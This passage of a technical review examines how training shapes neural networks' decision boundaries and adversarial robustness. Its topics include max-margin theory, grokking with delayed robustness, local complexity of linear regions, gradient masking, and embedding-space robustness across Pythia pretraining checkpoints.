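This outcome follows from the KKT conditions, which require each hidden neuron's weight vector to be a weighted sum of the training points that activate the neuron. If a neuron raises the "cat" score, its weight vector adds cats and subtracts dogs. Points at nearly right angles contribute little to each other's scores, so each point needs a substantial term of its own in at least one neuron's weight vector. Moving an input a small step away from all the cats and towards all the dogs therefore weakens the cat neurons and strengthens the dog neurons. With m perpendicular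 points, the effect on the score grows in proportion to m, while the length of the step grows only as √m.

With suitable biases added, the summing network in the breed example satisfies the KKT conditions exactly. Its normalised margin is 0.67, and its boundary is still 1.77 from every centre.

The theorem covers only the training points and requires fewer points than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also proved a version for larger datasets that limits only how many points have the smallest lead, but nobody can check that condition before training. In their experiments, the same perturbation still flipped almost all the points when there were far more points than dimensions, and widening the network didn't change the perturbation's size.

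Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. Each of k clusters has one label and a centre √d from the origin, and examples scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of σ per coordinate. Only the centres must be nearly perpendicular, so the dataset can be any size. If the training set has somewhat more than k examples and the training loss becomes low enough, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new examples accurately. But a perturbation much shorter than √d changes how this network classifies them, although there is another two-layer network for which the perturbation must have a length proportional to √d.

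The perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same one works on different examples and different trained networks. Frei and colleagues prove that these networks generalise well, so the same training process can produce both good test accuracy and a needlessly close boundary. This weakens the idea that the boundary comes close because a network has memorised its training set.

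### Learning the breeds separately

In *Feature Averaging* (ICLR 2025), Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan and colleagues analyse the whole training process, not only its end point. They prove that when the data form clusters with perpendicular centres, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of many cluster centres. The network then relies on the combined features without distinguishing them, which leaves it vulnerable to a small change to the input in the direction opposite to the average.

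They also prove that more detailed labels can prevent this. A two-layer network that learns to identify the individual clusters can become as robust as the data allow. In the breed example, such a network could score each breed by its own coordinate and answer with the species of the highest-scoring breed. The boundary would then be 7.07 from every centre. No classifier can keep its boundary farther than that from all the centres, because a cat centre and a dog centre are only 14.14 apart.

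In 2024, Hancheng Min and René Vidal argued that gradient flow can find a robust two-layer network for clustered data if the activation function is changed to a polynomial ReLU, which raises each neuron's positive input to a power. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Min and Vidal have since proved that such networks resist perturbations up to a constant size.

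The breed example shows why raising a neuron's input to a power might help. With ordinary ReLU, every example that activates a neuron has the same slope, so many breeds can pull on it equally. If the neuron cubes its input, a breed that activates it twice as strongly pulls four times as hard. A neuron that starts out responding slightly more to one breed therefore tends to specialise in it. Cubing also makes small changes harmless once the neurons have specialised. Suppose the score is the sum of the cubed cat coordinates minus the sum of the cubed dog coordinates, counting only positive coordinates. The boundary is again 7.07 from each centre. Sixteen dog coordinates of 0.3125 add up to 5, but their cubes add up to only 0.49, while a cat's cubed coordinate is about 900.

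These results depend on the assumption that the data contain separate clusters. They don't show that polynomial ReLU would make an ordinary image classifier robust.

### Two neurons and two training points

Even when training leads to the best boundary, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊,

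where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The training points are −1, with a negative label, and +1, with a positive one. The best boundary is therefore at 0, at a distance of 1 from both. Gradient descent with an exponential loss eventually puts it there, but for almost all initial weights that classify both points correctly with a low enough loss, the gap between the smaller distance and 1 shrinks only as 1/log t.

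To see why, consider the stage when each neuron responds to just one of the two points. The boundary is then at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Each update changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. It changes w₂ and b₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so w₂ + b₂ also stays fixed. As the two neurons' updates become balanced, b₂ − b₁ approaches half the sum of these two constants. The numerator's limit therefore depends on the initial weights, and the boundary converges to 0 only because the denominator grows like log t.

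The table shows one case with a step size of 0.1, starting from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and both biases at zero. The values are approximate solutions to the update equations.

| Step | Boundary position | Distance to the nearer point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10 million | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10¹³ | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The boundary starts in the best position, moves towards one training point within a few hundred steps and then takes trillions of steps to return most of the way. Training can therefore bring the boundary closer to a point and later move it away without any change in the data, the labels or the learning rate. The average of the two distances is exactly 1 at every step, so recording only the average would hide the movement.

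In 10,000 simulated runs with a standard random initialisation, 2,368 reached a low training loss. The rest began with at least one weight of the wrong sign or otherwise failed to fit the points. In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator approaches a value of at least 1. In those runs, the denominator must reach about 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of its best position, and that would take on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

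Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot efficiently find the most robust network even here. That is true if "efficiently" means coming arbitrarily close to the best boundary. For practical training, the loss of robustness may be modest, since the distance in the table never falls below about 80% of the maximum. Their guarantee for a finite number of steps is weaker still. At the earliest step it covers, it ensures only that the boundary is at least 0.024 from the best position. They think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics could arise in part of a larger network, but they have not proved this.

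### Features and the boundary in the XOR problem

In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) tracked both the features and the boundary in a problem where the correct ones are known. Each input has d coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on whether the first two have the same sign. The correct boundary consists of the two lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so no linear classifier can solve the problem.

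The network has two layers of weights and no biases, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, using new examples at each step. Early in training, the neurons grow almost independently of each other. Their weights in the plane of the first two coordinates start small compared with the rest, but the useful part of these weights grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, this part doubles about every 270 steps.

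The neurons gradually form four groups, one pointing each way along each diagonal of the plane. Neurons that push the score toward "opposite signs" lie along one diagonal, and those that push it toward "equal signs" lie along the other. If the groups have equal strength, the network's score is proportional to |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, which is zero exactly where x₁ or x₂ is zero. If the groups along one diagonal were 10% stronger, each of the two boundary lines would tilt by about 3 degrees. The boundary therefore depends on both the directions of the groups and their relative strengths.

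In a simulation with 600 input dimensions and 400 neurons, Braun and Imaizumi plotted the neurons' weights over the network's predictions at three stages of training. The boundary became sharper as the neurons lined up with the diagonals, and the four groups stayed roughly equal in strength. This is direct evidence that a feature and its boundary can develop together. But the plots show only the plane of the two relevant coordinates, and Braun and Imaizumi did not measure distances to the boundary over time, so we can't tell from this simulation whether a directional margin would have revealed the feature earlier or later than the weights did.

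The final boundary has to lie close to many inputs. About 15% of them have x₁ or x₂ within 0.1 of zero, so even a perfect classifier would have low adversarial accuracy on these inputs. Braun and Imaizumi prove that, for large enough d, the trained network almost always classifies an input correctly if x₁ and x₂ are both farther from zero than a fixed amount. Their bound on the average loss shrinks as 1/√(log log d), which changes little between 600 dimensions and a million.

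Other simulations show that learning the relevant features and learning the correct boundary can happen separately. When the inputs had five times the variance along one diagonal as along the other, the neurons' directions became disordered, but the network still found the correct boundary. When the true boundary was the curve x₂ = sin(x₁), the weights stayed in the plane of the two coordinates that determine the label, but the learned boundary was almost straight and training stalled after about 5,000 epochs.

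### Assumptions that practical training breaks

Raw photographs come nowhere near meeting Vardi and colleagues' condition on the angles between points. Pixel values are never negative, so even unrelated images point in similar directions. If two images have pixel values that vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.8. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the condition would then allow less than one training image. If preprocessing lowered the largest cosine to 0.1, the condition would allow three images.

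Clusters make the requirement easier to meet, but it remains strict. With ten exactly perpendicular centres in 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' assumption limits the distance between a typical example and its centre to about 1.7% of the centre's length. Photographs within a CIFAR-10 class vary far more than that. However, the averaging described in the proofs could also happen where the assumptions fail, as Vardi and colleagues' experiments with larger datasets suggest.

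Most image classifiers also have many more layers than the two in the theorems on non-robust convergence, and many use batch normalisation. Biases in any layer after the first break homogeneity, although Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin also rose in networks with such biases. Their proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, because their result for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth activation functions.

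Weight decay changes the long-term behaviour because it stops the weights from growing without limit. The 1/log t rates depend on that growth, so they don't directly describe the networks of Papyan and colleagues, whose boundaries moved away from test images late in training. Earlier work cited by Soudry and colleagues shows that, in the linear case, very weak weight decay still favours nearly the same direction. Label smoothing changes the argument more, because it penalises extreme confidence, so enlarging the logits indefinitely no longer keeps lowering the loss.

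All the maximum-margin theorems also apply only once the network has classified every training point correctly. They don't cover the first epoch, when Mickisch and colleagues saw the largest changes in distance, or language models that never fit all their training data. Some studies report that robustness appears long after test accuracy has levelled off. The theorems do cover that period, but they allow the boundary to move in either direction.

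## Robustness that appears long after test accuracy has levelled off

Some networks classify their training data almost perfectly early in training but become accurate on new data only much later, a delay called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tested networks on adversarial examples throughout training. They found that adversarial accuracy often began to rise only after test accuracy had levelled off, which they called delayed robustness. They attribute this to the edges between the network's linear regions, which move away from the data late in training and gather near the decision boundary.

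### Adversarial accuracy over very long runs

Humayun and colleagues' main example is a narrow ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or batch normalisation. Its adversarial accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 updates, and by 200,000 updates it was almost as high as its accuracy on unaltered test images. Those 200,000 updates would be 256 epochs with batches of 64 images or 2,048 epochs with batches of 512, the two batch sizes they compared in another experiment.

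They also trained a four-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer on only 1,000 MNIST images, in batches of 200, for 100,000 updates. Adversarial accuracy again began to rise after about 10,000 updates. An epoch here is five updates, so the rise began around epoch 2,000 of 20,000. By comparison, Mickisch and colleagues saw the decision boundary move closer to Fashion-MNIST images over only 40 epochs.

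Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 behaved similarly, as did a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Humayun and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of another MNIST network by eight, which is known to induce grokking. Test accuracy and adversarial accuracy both rose late, and adversarial accuracy peaked repeatedly.

All these runs used the Adam optimiser. The attack was PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, with six values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20 and a step size of 0.0156. PGD took 100 steps on MNIST and ten on the other image datasets. Ten steps can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the maximum perturbation allowed at the two largest values of ε, 0.16 and 0.20.

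### Counting the neurons that switch near an input

A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, these points form a flat surface in input space. In later layers, the surfaces bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. Together, the surfaces form the boundaries of the linear regions. The same neurons stay on throughout a region, so the network is a single affine function there, f(x) = Ax + b.

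A deep network has too many regions to count, even near one image. Humayun and colleagues instead estimate how many neurons switch within a small neighbourhood of an input x, and call this the local complexity.

1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Form the 2P points x ± r·v_p, which make a cross-shaped frame around x with radius r.
2. Compute the pre-activation of every first-layer neuron at all 2P points. Count the neurons that are positive at some points and negative at others, because their switching surfaces must pass through the frame.
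3. Apply the activation function and pass the 2P results to the next layer, where they form a new, somewhat distorted frame. Count the neurons that change sign there, and continue through the remaining layers.
4. Add up the counts from all layers, then average the totals over many inputs.

As a small example, let x = (1, 0.5) and r = 0.1, and use the two coordinate axes as directions. The first layer has two neurons with pre-activations a = x₁ − x₂ − 0.45 and b = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The second layer has one neuron with pre-activation c = [b]₊ − 2[a]₊ − 0.35, where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero.

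| Frame point | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0.6) | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.15 | 0.4 | −0.25 |

Neurons a and c change sign within the frame but b does not, so the local complexity at x is 2. The calculation uses neither labels nor the loss. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would not change the result, so it is unaffected by the growth of the logits, which distorts the results of some attacks.

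Most of the image experiments used 25 directions and a radius of 0.005, with about 1,000 training images and at least as many test images and random points. The method follows only the corners of the frame, so it becomes less reliable as the layers distort the frame. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed small up to a radius of about 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also compared the estimate with exact counts of linear regions from SplineCam, which computes the regions on a two-dimensional slice of input space. Across 20 checkpoints of an MNIST network, the estimate and the exact counts rose and fell in the same pattern.

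The frame is much smaller than the attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.66, more than 300 times the frame's radius of 0.005. Humayun and colleagues report similar trends with larger frames, but a low count within the small frame doesn't show that a change as large as the attack would stay within one region.

### Three phases of local complexity

In nearly all the runs, local complexity near the data went through three phases. In the first it fell, except when the initial weights were scaled up. In the second it rose, generally until the network had fitted its training data. In the MNIST network, it could rise more around training images than around test images, but in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 it was almost the same around both.

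Late in training, local complexity around the images fell again, and adversarial accuracy rose during this second fall. Local complexity also fell around random points in the MNIST runs, so the switching surfaces had not simply moved from the images to arbitrary places. To see where they had gone, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the regions on a slice through three training images. Large regions had formed around the images and many small ones had clustered along the decision boundary, a change the group calls region migration.

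In the MNIST network with scaled-up initial weights, two windows near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273. Neurons in the deeper layers contributed most to this pattern, because earlier layers let them switch in more localised parts of the input space.

The crowding makes geometric sense. If a classifier is confident on both sides of its decision boundary, its scores have to change quickly across it, and a ReLU network can change its slope only at the edges of regions. An accurate and confident network could therefore be almost flat around the data, with most of its bends near the boundary. This does not explain why the rearrangement comes so late, and Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the second fall or its timing.

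### Changing the network and the data

The group then varied one training choice at a time and recorded the effect on delayed robustness.

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
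| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and a small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

For width, depth and weight decay on MNIST, the plots that Humayun and colleagues cite show local complexity rather than adversarial accuracy, so those rows rest on an assumed link between the two. The batch size result also depends on whether time is measured in updates or epochs. An update with 512 images processes eight times as much data as one with 64, so a rise that comes after fewer updates may still come after more epochs.

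The two rows on training data fit the earlier evidence on memorisation. Adding images with correct labels made the second fall happen earlier, while adding images with random labels made the preceding rise last longer. This is presumably because separating randomly labelled images, which share only a label, required more bends near the data.

The effect of weight decay on region migration is unclear. The table lists a delay, but according to the paper's discussion, weight decay can delay migration or speed it up, depending on its strength. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) saw local complexity fall earlier and to a lower final level in MNIST networks with more weight decay.

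Batch normalisation matters most in practice because so many image classifiers use it. Humayun and colleagues explain its effect with a calculation. Let z be the input to a layer and w the weights of one neuron. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the batch average μ of w·z, so, before any learned shift, the neuron switches where w·z = μ. The distance from z to that surface is |w·z − μ| / ‖w‖, and setting μ to the average minimises the mean squared distance over the batch. If ‖w‖ = 1 and three images give w·z values of 4, 5 and 6, the switching surface of a neuron without a bias is 4, 5 and 6 units away from them. After batch normalisation, the distances are 1, 0 and 1. The layer therefore keeps pulling switching surfaces towards the data, which is the opposite direction to region migration.

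In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising throughout training. Yet Papyan and colleagues found that distances to the decision boundary grew late in the training of ResNets and DenseNets, which normally include batch normalisation. These distances may therefore grow late in training without region migration, although the two groups used different optimisers and attacks.

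The word "always" in the title of Humayun and colleagues' paper is too strong, given their own results with batch normalisation. Grokking in the original sense also depends on the setting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe grokking in realistic tasks have failed, but accepts that adversarial robustness can keep improving after validation performance has levelled off. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in a simple linear regression model and that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

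### Whether region migration causes robustness

The main evidence that region migration causes robustness is timing. Humayun and colleagues write that the second fall in local complexity always preceded the onset of delayed robustness or delayed generalisation. We would expect this order if migration were the cause, but another change in the weights could produce both the fall in local complexity and the later robustness.

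A large region around an image does not by itself put the decision boundary far away. A linear classifier has a single region and a local complexity of zero everywhere, and its boundary can be as close to the data as one likes. Suppose that, in a ReLU network, every point within an ℓ2 distance R of an image lies in the same region. Let φ be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival in the linear formula, and let g be the gradient of that lead. The distance d to the boundary then satisfies

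d = φ/‖g‖ if φ/‖g‖ ≤ R, and d ≥ R otherwise.

If the lead is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the formula gives 0.5. When R is 0.1, the formula guarantees only that the boundary is at least 0.1 away. If R grows to 1 while the lead and gradient stay the same, the distance is exactly 0.5, but the distance may have been 0.5 before R grew. Larger regions make the distance easier to certify. For the boundary to move farther away than 0.5 in this example, the lead would have to grow relative to the gradient.

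*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) explains late robustness in terms of this gradient. It studies the matrix A that the network applies in the region around an image x. If the bias is zero and A has rank one, the logits there are c(u·x), where u is a unit vector and c lists one number per class. This linear formula places the boundary where u·x = 0, at an ℓ2 distance of ‖x‖·|cos θ| from x, where θ is the angle between u and x. The distance is greatest when u points along x, and an attack that follows the formula would then have to erase the image completely before the answer changed.

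Walker and colleagues prove that this alignment is the most robust choice for the region's affine map, under the same assumptions about bias and rank. The proof doesn't cover neighbouring regions, where the boundary may be much closer. They also added a penalty on the size of A to the training loss and report that grokking came much sooner than with weight decay. The penalty acts on the network's slopes, so this result supports an explanation based on slopes at least as much as one based on the number of regions. One of their robustness tests, on artificial data with 40,000 coordinates, used random noise, which is a much weaker test than adversarial perturbations.

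Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest internal activations in trained networks to zero. This raised local complexity, and attacks then changed more of the networks' predictions. Accuracy on unaltered inputs also fell, so the intervention did more than remove the networks' large regions. A cleaner experiment would change local complexity while holding accuracy and gradient size fixed, but nobody appears to have found a way to do this.

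### What theory says about local complexity and robustness

Patel and Montúfar set out to explain these observations mathematically. They define local complexity differently, as the average density of region edges over the data. To find the density at an input, they add small Gaussian noise to every bias, which shifts the edges slightly at random. They then compute the expected area of the edges inside a small ball around the input and divide it by the ball's volume. The density is the limit of this ratio as the ball shrinks. For a network with a single input number, the density is the expected number of kinks per unit length.

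An approximate formula adds up a contribution from each neuron. A neuron contributes more if its pre-activation is close to the value at which the neuron switches, and if the pre-activation changes steeply with the input. It contributes nothing when later layers block its signal from reaching the output.

To connect this density to robustness, Patel and Montúfar use the total variation TV, the average length of the gradient of the network's output over the data. For a network with a single output they prove that

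TV · L·k / C − s ≤ LC,

where LC is the local complexity, L is the number of layers, k is a positive constant that depends on the bias noise, and s collects two correction terms that may be quite small. C measures sensitivity. For each hidden layer, take the greatest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change, and C is the largest of these factors. If C stays fixed, a low local complexity forces the average gradient to be small.

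Patel and Montúfar prove the step from small gradients to a distant boundary only for networks with one input number. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gives a density of 0.5, and the score at some input is above 0.4. A nearby input is adversarial only if its score is below zero, a drop of more than 0.4. That drop alone would add more than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the total variation. So if the total variation is at most 0.2, there is no adversarial input within any interval around the original input that stays inside the range of the data.

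The argument fails for images with thousands of pixels. In one dimension, any route to an adversarial input crosses a stretch that holds a fixed share of the data. In many dimensions, the score can drop sharply inside a thin channel that comes close to an image but fills almost none of the space, so the drop hardly affects the average gradient. Adversarial attacks are designed to find such directions.

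Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment with a four-layer network and 1,000 images. When they doubled the usual scale of the initial weights, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while adversarial accuracy rose. With the usual scale, adversarial accuracy still rose and local complexity still fell, but total variation sometimes increased. They trace the increase to a larger C. Growing logits would have this effect, because multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies total variation and C by ten but leaves local complexity and the decision boundary unchanged. The inequality still holds, but in the runs where total variation increased, robustness improved without the smaller gradients that were supposed to explain it.

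Patel and Montúfar show that the size of the weights sets an upper limit on local complexity, so weight decay can reduce it. The limit is consistent with local complexity falling late in training, but it doesn't predict when or whether this will happen.

### Could growing logits hide adversarial inputs?

Delayed robustness might also be partly gradient masking, because growing logits can make PGD fail. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that multiplying a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed its accuracy under PGD.

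Long training without weight decay tends to enlarge a network's logits. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks on grokking tasks after they had reached 100% training accuracy. The updates mostly enlarged the logits without moving the decision boundary. Eventually the correct class's logit exceeded the others by so much that the computer rounded that class's part of the gradient to zero, which could stop learning.

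The same rounding distorts PGD once the lead exceeds about 17. The attack then optimizes only for higher logits on the wrong classes and no longer for a lower logit on the correct class.

The distortion can be large. Suppose the correct class's logit has the gradient (2, 1) with respect to two pixel values, and the only other class's logit has (1, −1). The best ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers both pixel values and reduces the correct logit's lead by 3ε. If the correct class's part of the loss gradient rounds to zero, the attack follows (1, −1) instead, raising the first value and lowering the second, which reduces the lead by only ε. PGD would then need three times the ε to reach the boundary, even though the boundary had not moved.

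In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found that leads kept growing when they trained without weight decay and used a version of the loss that avoids the rounding. Humayun and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay, so their later checkpoints may well have passed the threshold on many images. This is an inference, because they do not report logit sizes.

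The size of the reported effect is another reason for doubt. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the smallest ε tested, 0.03, is just under 8/255. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD kept only 51% accuracy. An ordinary ResNet18 that loses almost no accuracy at a similar ε would be far more robust than a network trained for that purpose. If the CIFAR-10 inputs were standardised first, the same ε would be smaller in pixel terms, perhaps about 2/255, and the result would be less surprising. But a ten-step attack that works poorly at late checkpoints would also produce this result, much as three-step PGD produced a false gain in Pan's experiments.

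Other evidence suggests that part of the rise is real. Humayun and colleagues repeated one evaluation with AutoAttack, and robustness still rose late. Fahradyan and colleagues also report a late rise under AutoAttack at ε = 0.03, using a fully connected MNIST network with shortcut connections between its layers. Large logits are much less likely to make AutoAttack miss adversarial examples, partly because it uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. That loss performed best on average in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack. Lyu and Li's long MNIST run also showed late gains under the Carlini–Wagner attack, mostly at larger ε.

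The fall in local complexity is further evidence that the networks really change late in training, because larger logits alone would not change it. However, the fall could itself make attacks harder. If a network is nearly flat around an image and steep near the boundary, an attack starts with little information about where the nearest boundary is. Patel and Montúfar point out that small gradients limit attacks like PGD, but an attack that fails for this reason does not show that the boundary is far away.

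A late rise in robustness is therefore credible for small MNIST networks, but we don't know how large it is in the ResNet18. Humayun and colleagues say that robustness under AutoAttack increases but give no figures in the text, so it's unclear how much of the near-perfect robustness under PGD would remain under AutoAttack.

Researchers could use saved checkpoints to test for gradient masking, by finding perturbations that fool the network at 10,000 updates and applying them to the same images at 200,000. If many of them still changed the prediction on images where PGD no longer finds a successful perturbation, part of the reported rise in robustness would be due to gradient masking.

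## Language models: robustness across pretraining checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, so it is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, often about 50,000. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) extends the study of decision boundaries from ordinary classifiers to language models. Text inputs are harder to perturb because words are discrete and can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

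### Perturbing vectors instead of text

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training (768 of them in Pythia 160M, a small model). Researchers can attack the model by changing these embeddings slightly and checking whether the predicted next token changes. Humayun and colleagues did this in 2024 with a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and Fahradyan and colleagues have since done it with models trained on far more text.

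The perturbed vectors usually match no token. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). An attack that changes "cat" to (0.9, 0.1) moves it by 0.14, but no text would give the model that vector. Replacing "cat" with "dog" moves the embedding by 1.41, ten times as far. A model can therefore withstand every small change to its embeddings and still give a different answer when a user changes one word.

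The scale of the space is another difficulty, because a model learns its embeddings and can enlarge them during training, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Take the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 again, and let (3, 4) be a token's embedding, which is 4 from the boundary. If training doubles every embedding and halves w, every token keeps its score, but this token moves to (6, 8) and its margin, the distance to the boundary, doubles to 8. A rise in robustness at a fixed ε therefore means little unless the embeddings have kept their size. Dividing each margin by the typical distance between tokens would be a safer measure.

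### Massive activations and neuron thresholds

Fahradyan and colleagues connect robustness to a few extremely large numbers inside the network. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a language model passes to the next. They call a value in a hidden state a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were massive, and they were always in the same two coordinates.

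The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced these values with their averages, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on five tests stayed at 68.9%, but setting them to zero lowered it to 36.8%. The researchers conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases.

A large coordinate can also move a hidden state away from the thresholds at which neurons switch. Suppose a neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1. At the hidden state (2, 0.5) its pre-activation is 0.6, and since its weight vector has length 1, the threshold is 0.6 away. Raising the first coordinate to 100 increases the distance to 59.4, so a small perturbation that could have switched the neuron no longer can.

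Fahradyan and colleagues turn this into a proposition about one layer. Let x_k be the large coordinate of the layer's input and x_₋k the vector of all the others. Neuron i has weights w_i and bias b_i. For some η between 0 and 1, the proposition assumes that

‖x_₋k‖ < η|x_k| and |w_i,k| > η‖w_i,₋k‖ for every neuron i.

The first condition makes the large coordinate dominate the input. The second requires every neuron to give that coordinate enough weight that the others can't cancel it. The input is then more than δ away from every threshold in the layer whenever

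|x_k| > max_i (δ‖w_i‖ + |b_i|) / (|w_i,k| − η‖w_i,₋k‖).

For the neuron above, with η = 0.5 and δ = 10, the right-hand side is 11/0.2 = 55.

The second condition is demanding because it covers every neuron, and a massive activation in coordinate k has no effect on a neuron with zero weight there. With random Gaussian weights, 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the neuron whose weight on coordinate k is closest to zero would typically require η to be below about 0.000015. The massive activation would then have to be about 70,000 times the length of the rest of the vector. Trained weights aren't random, but the proposition doesn't explain why training would satisfy the condition.

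A second theorem covers a whole ReLU network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry a large coordinate forward. A perturbation can grow by a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix. If α is 1, the guarantee must allow for a perturbation 2,048 times as large by the twelfth layer. The theorem guarantees only that the perturbed input stays in the same linear region, and the decision boundary can still be close if the network's slope there is steep.

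Neither result covers attention, which mixes information between tokens, or layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before most operations in a transformer. Layer normalisation changes the argument considerably. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is 1,000 and the rest have a typical size of 1. Normalisation divides them all by about 36, so the large coordinate becomes 27.7, close to its maximum possible value, and the others shrink to about 0.03. Increasing the large coordinate further would barely change its normalised value but would shrink everything else, including any perturbation. Massive activations might therefore make a transformer more robust by damping perturbations, although this would also weaken the information about the text. Fahradyan and colleagues kept layer normalisation in their transformers and report that it didn't prevent the late gains in robustness, whereas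 batch normalisation does in image networks.

### The Pythia checkpoints

The Pythia models suit this kind of study because EleutherAI, the group that trained them, released 154 checkpoints of each, from step 0 to step 143,000. Fahradyan and colleagues measured three quantities at successive checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B.

1. The sum of the three largest activations in each token's hidden state, averaged over tokens and texts and tracked across the layers.
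2. Local complexity, the number of neurons that switch near an input, with 12 directions and a radius of 0.005 in embedding space.
3. Adversarial accuracy on the next token, under AutoAttack applied to the embeddings.

In both models, the large activations grew, local complexity fell and adversarial accuracy rose at about the same time. The group reports the same trend in other Pythia sizes. They used an ε of 0.001 for the 160M model but give no ε for the 1.4B model. They plot the curves without giving values in the text.

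The attack on the language models was weaker than the full AutoAttack, because the group ran AutoAttack's gradient-free random search only on images. The other three attacks, with 10 steps and 5 restarts each, all follow gradients, so the language-model results are less protected against gradient masking than the image results.

Because ε is fixed, the perturbation would have become smaller relative to Pythia's embeddings if they grew during pretraining. Local complexity is also sensitive to scale. When Humayun and colleagues moved a neighbourhood of fixed size away from the origin, fewer neurons switched inside it. Larger embeddings alone could therefore both lower local complexity and raise adversarial accuracy. Plotting the average embedding length at each checkpoint would show how much this matters.

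Robustness rose relatively early in Pythia's training, while small image models become robust only long after their test accuracy has levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the difference, since Humayun and colleagues found that networks became robust earlier when trained on more data. That evidence comes from MNIST networks trained on 1,000 to 60,000 images, whereas Pythia was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Model size could also explain the difference, because robustness came earlier when Humayun and colleagues increased their GPT from 6 to 12 layers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one Pythia architecture on different-sized subsets of its data.

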